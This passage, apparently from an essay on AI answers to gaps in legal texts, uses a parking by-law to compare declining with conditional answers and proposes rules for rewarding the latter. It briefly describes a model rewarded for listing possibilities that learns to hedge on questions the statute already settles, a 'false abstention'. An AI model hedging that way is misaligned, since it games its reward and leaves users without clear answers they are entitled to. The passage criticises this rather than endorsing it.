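- **Conditional answer:** "The fine is 50, but no section sets a date. If a national law sets a general deadline for fines, that one applies. If there is none, a court may expect payment within a reasonable time. The council can tell you what it will accept, and paying now avoids the problem."

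Both answers keep to the text without inventing a deadline. The conditional answer is much more useful because it tells the driver what to look up, whom to ask and what is safe to do meanwhile. It also meets the strongest objections to declining, since the driver learns what to expect and who has the authority to decide.

Listing possibilities also has risks. A driver may treat the first possibility as the answer, and the list may leave out the one that a court would choose. A model rewarded for listing possibilities could also start to hedge on easy questions. For example, it might say, "If a court reads 'motor car' narrowly, you may be able to enter at noon." This may sound helpful, but it is a false abstention because the statute already settles the question.

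A developer can limit these risks by giving credit for a conditional answer only when the gap is real and the model names a source for each possibility, such as another statute or a court's power to set a date. "Many towns allow 30 days" would earn no credit as a statement of the driver's duty, but it could earn credit as a prediction if the model labelled it as one. The five contracts that every model got wrong are a good reason not to accept the prediction as the whole answer.

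The model also should not give a conditional answer when it has seen only part of the by-law, since the rest might set a date. A driver charged with the offence of paying late needs neither reply, because the ban on analogy already means there is no offence.
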